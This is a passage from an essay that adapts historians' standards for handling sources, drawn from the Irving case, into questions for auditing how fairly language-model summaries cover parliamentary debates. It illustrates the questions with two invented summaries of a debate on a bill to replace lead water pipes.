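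Schneider prefers the term "conscientious historian", which Gray also used, because the criteria allow historians to have opinions. She describes a case in which a judge apparently disregarded a historian's testimony because the historian belonged to a profeminist group, and argues that the judge should have looked for errors in the testimony instead. By the same reasoning, a language model's left-leaning answers to opinion questions are a reason to check its summaries carefully, but they do not show that the summaries are slanted.

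The pattern of Irving's errors counted against him because they all favored Hitler. Careless mistakes should fall on both sides. If a model makes ten independent errors, each equally likely to help either party, there is about a 2 percent chance that nine or more will help the same one. An auditor can therefore detect a tilt from fairly few errors, provided they come from different debates and are not one mistake repeated. In court, the pattern was evidence of Irving's intent, but an auditor can ignore intent when judging a model, because readers get the same one-sided account whether or not the tilt is intended.

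### From criteria to questions

The table turns each criterion into a question about a summary.

| Criterion | Question | Existing measure | Measure someone could build | Work for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservations about sources | Does the reader learn that a passage is an insertion or a majority's report? | None | Check that every sentence based on such a passage carries a flag | Spotting insertions that the record does not mark |
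| Counterevidence | If a member rebutted a claim, does the rebuttal appear? | Cunningham and colleagues' argument networks, in part | Share of rebuttals kept, by party | Deciding whether a rebuttal was serious |
| Even-handed selection | Did each side's best arguments survive? | Coverage by speaker and party; swap tests, if the auditor runs them on summaries | Have members rank their own arguments, then see which ranks survive | Judging strength when members disagree |
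| Speculation | Can the reader tell the record from the summarizer's inferences? | Entailment checks, which find unsupported sentences | Check that those sentences are worded as inferences | Claims about what a legislature intended |
| Cuts and translation | Would restoring the missing words change the meaning? | Quotation matching; entailment checks, in part | Restore the neighboring sentences and compare | Excerpts that are accurate but misleading |
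| Equal doubt | Does the summary check both sides' claims equally? | None for summaries | Share of false claims corrected, by party | Deciding which disputed claims are false |
| Motives | Does the summary treat all speakers' motives by the same rule? | None | Count of phrases that attribute motives, by party | Almost everything else |

Existing measures are best at checking the words in a summary and counting which words were applied to whom. They are weakest at assessing how a summary handles doubt, origin and motive, because that requires knowledge about the speakers and documents.

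An entailment check is not enough to answer the fifth question. Suppose a member says, "I will vote for this bill, although I expect it to fail within a year." A summary that reads "She said she would vote for the bill" passes the check because it follows from the speech, but it leaves out her doubt, which changes what the reader thinks of her support. A program could flag such cases by giving a second model the claim with and without its context and asking whether the speaker's position seems different. Because almost any omission changes the position slightly, a person would then have to decide which changes matter.

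For the sixth question, an auditor could insert the same clearly false claim into a transcript twice, once under each party's name, and count how often the summary corrects it.

### Two summaries of one debate

Suppose the bill in the invented 100-seat chamber requires towns to replace their lead water pipes within five years or pay a fine. Party A supports it with 14 arguments, mostly about the undisputed benefits of clean water. The party also claims that no town has missed such a deadline, although an official report lists twelve that have.

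The opposition makes six arguments. Party B's best argument is that, according to the labor ministry, the country has only half the plumbers it would need. Party B also objects to roadworks and claims that the bill will cost households $400 a year, when the official estimate is $40. Party C argues that landlords will pass the cost on to tenants, and nobody replies. Party A agrees to give small towns three more years, and the bill passes.

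The first summary gives each side 29 words:

> Supporters said that lead pipes harm children, that new pipes would cost households just $40 a year, and that no town had ever missed a deadline of this kind. Opponents complained that workmen would dig up quiet streets, and that the bill would cost households $400 a year, although the official estimate put the cost at only $40. The bill passed by 60 votes to 40.

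The second gives party A 44 words and the opposition 56:

> Party A said the bill would protect children from lead, among other benefits. Party B answered that towns could not meet the five-year deadline, because the country had only half the plumbers they would need. Party A said no town had ever missed such a deadline, but an official report listed twelve that had. Party A agreed to give small towns three more years. Party B also said the bill would cost households $400 a year, but the official estimate was $40. Party C objected that landlords would pass the cost on to tenants, and nobody replied. The bill passed by 60 votes to 40.

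If the standard is equal space for each side, the first summary has no slant and the second has a slant of +0.06 toward the opposition. Every sentence in the first summary is accurate, but it fails the test of even-handed selection because it keeps the opposition's weakest arguments and drops the two best. It fails the counterevidence test because it includes party A's claim about deadlines without the official report that contradicts it. It also fails the test of equal doubt because it corrects party B's false claim but not party A's. That correction takes up ten of the opposition's 29 words, so the equal word count hides a further imbalance.

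A reader of the first summary would think the opponents were worried about noise and bad at arithmetic, while a reader of the second would know that the main dispute was about the deadline and that the opposition won a concession on it.

The second summary should say that the figure for plumbers came from the labor ministry, so that readers can decide how far to trust the figure. A supporter of the bill could also object that the summary keeps only two of party A's 14 arguments but three of the opposition's six. It covers party A's other dozen with the phrase "among other benefits," which is defensible because nobody disputed them and undisputed points need less space. If party B had disputed those benefits, the phrase would have hidden much of the debate.

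### Where the comparison with historians breaks down

Historians sign their work and usually state a thesis, so readers know what to argue with. They explain which sources they used and why, and reviewers who know the same archive can object in print. A model's summary usually has no named author, stated thesis, explanation of sources, or published review by specialists.

The lack of reviewers may be the most serious difference. Stack argues that historians approach objectivity only collectively, by testing each other's work against shared standards. Evans, whom Stack discusses, compares historians to painters sitting around a mountain. Their pictures differ, but all show a mountain, and anyone who paints a fried egg has gone beyond the limits of interpretation. The comparison depends on having several painters, and if one model writes every summary of a debate, there are no summaries from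 other perspectives to compare.

However, historians' safeguards are weaker than they sound. Reputable publishers released Irving's books, and other historians of Germany reviewed some of them favorably. Exposing him took about four years of research, which no parliament could repeat for every summary.

Models are also easier to test than historians. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, US judges who assess expert evidence consider whether the expert's method is testable and how often it produces errors. Schneider argues that these factors suit history badly. They suit a summarizer well, because an auditor can run it a hundred times on the same transcript, exchange the parties' names and count the mistakes, whereas a historian such as Irving could not have repeated his work that way.

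The best substitute for a historian's signature is the name of an office that takes responsibility for the summary and answers complaints. Naming the model and its developer also helps, but complaining to a distant company is unlikely to get a summary corrected.

### Would stating the selection rule help?

According to Finn and Khosrowi, the steps that archive assistants skip include choosing sources by stated criteria. A summarizer could restore part of this step by adding a note. For the second summary, the note might read: "This summary includes each party's main argument, factual claims that official figures contradict, unanswered objections, and changes to the bill. It omits 15 of the 20 arguments."

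A note like this lets critics check the summary against its own stated rule. If they find another unanswered objection in the transcript, the summary does not follow that rule.

But accurately stating a bad rule does not fix the summary. The first summary could carry the accurate note "Each side receives equal space", and readers might trust it more as a result. A vague rule, such as "This summary covers the most important arguments", is no better, because it would fit almost any selection. The note should therefore explain how the summarizer chose arguments as well as how it divided the space.

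The model may also not have followed the stated rule. Cunningham and colleagues told models to give all speakers equal attention, but this did not reduce the models' neglect of people who spoke mid-debate. A publisher that copied this instruction into a note would have stated its intentions but described the summary inaccurately.

An auditor can test a rule by asking a person to apply it to the transcript without seeing the summary. Two random selections of five from the 20 arguments would have one or two in common on average. If the person and the model choose four or five of the same arguments, the rule probably describes the selection well. If they agree on only two, either the rule is too vague or the model did not follow it. Repeating this for a few dozen debates would take little effort, and the publisher could print the result beside the rule.

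### Is summarizing a clerk's task?

Some people would reject the comparison with historians because they see summarizing a debate as a clerk's task, for which the only test is fidelity to the record. Clerks can serve every party because they do not assess anyone's motives or decide whose case was stronger. A parliament that asked its summarizer to practice source criticism would give software a power it denies its own staff. Fidelity is also easier to check than fairness, and a losing party is more likely to accept a ruling on fidelity.

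This is a strong argument against some of the criteria. A summary that told readers a member opposed the bill "to please donors" would start a dispute the record could not settle, so questions of motive are better left to historians and journalists. The main exception is a motive the speaker stated openly. Summaries should likewise express reservations about sources with fixed labels, such as "inserted text", rather than comments on a speaker's honesty.

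It is less persuasive as an argument for fidelity alone. Cutting a six-hour debate to 100 words requires far more selection than producing a nearly verbatim transcript. Each sentence in the first summary of the pipes debate is faithful, but together they give a false picture of the whole. Defenders of the clerk's view could reasonably reply that fidelity means fidelity to the whole debate, but checking this means answering the historians' questions about counterevidence, selection and misleading cuts. Even the United Nations' précis-writers, who are about as close to clerks as summarizers get, use judgment about what to condense.

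### Historians disagree too

A second objection is that historians have never settled these norms. Maza, in *Facts or Fictions*, describes wide agreement that authors' politics and tastes shape their accounts, but much room for debate beyond that. Keith Jenkins, a postmodernist critic, argued that no historian can reach the past as it was, and recommended Hayden White over more traditional guides to method. Evans replied that objective historical knowledge is both desirable and attainable. David Harlan attacked Haskell on different grounds, arguing that American historians had given up moral reflection for a preoccupation with method. In Harlan's view, a history could follow every rule on Schneider's list and still fail at its main purpose.

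These disputes are mostly about what a good history can achieve. The Irving criteria, which are mostly prohibitions, are much less controversial. A person who doubts that any account is objective can still object to cutting a quotation so that it reverses the speaker's meaning. Harlan's complaint matters little for a parliamentary summary, since few readers want moral reflection from one.

Schneider raises the more troubling problem that the standard may favor conventional accounts over those that try to recover the experience of people with less power. Her answer is to apply the standard just as strictly to conventional accounts. That helps when the neglected evidence exists, but it would not help the tenants in the pipes debate if party C had lost its seats and nobody else had mentioned the tenants, because all seven questions about a summary start from what the record contains.

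Some politicians may also distrust the American Historical Association as a judge of fairness. In early 2026 the Association reported that its council had endorsed a statement opposing the secretary of the interior's order that the National Park Service revise exhibits and programs to avoid "ideological bias". The statement called the order an intrusion into the integrity of historical presentation. Each side accused the other of distorting history. A legislator who supported the order is unlikely to accept that a summary is fair just because it meets the Association's standards.

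A parliament does not have to rely on historians' authority if its own parties adopt the questions. It could show members of each party the two summaries of the pipes debate, with party names hidden, and ask which they would accept if they had been in opposition.
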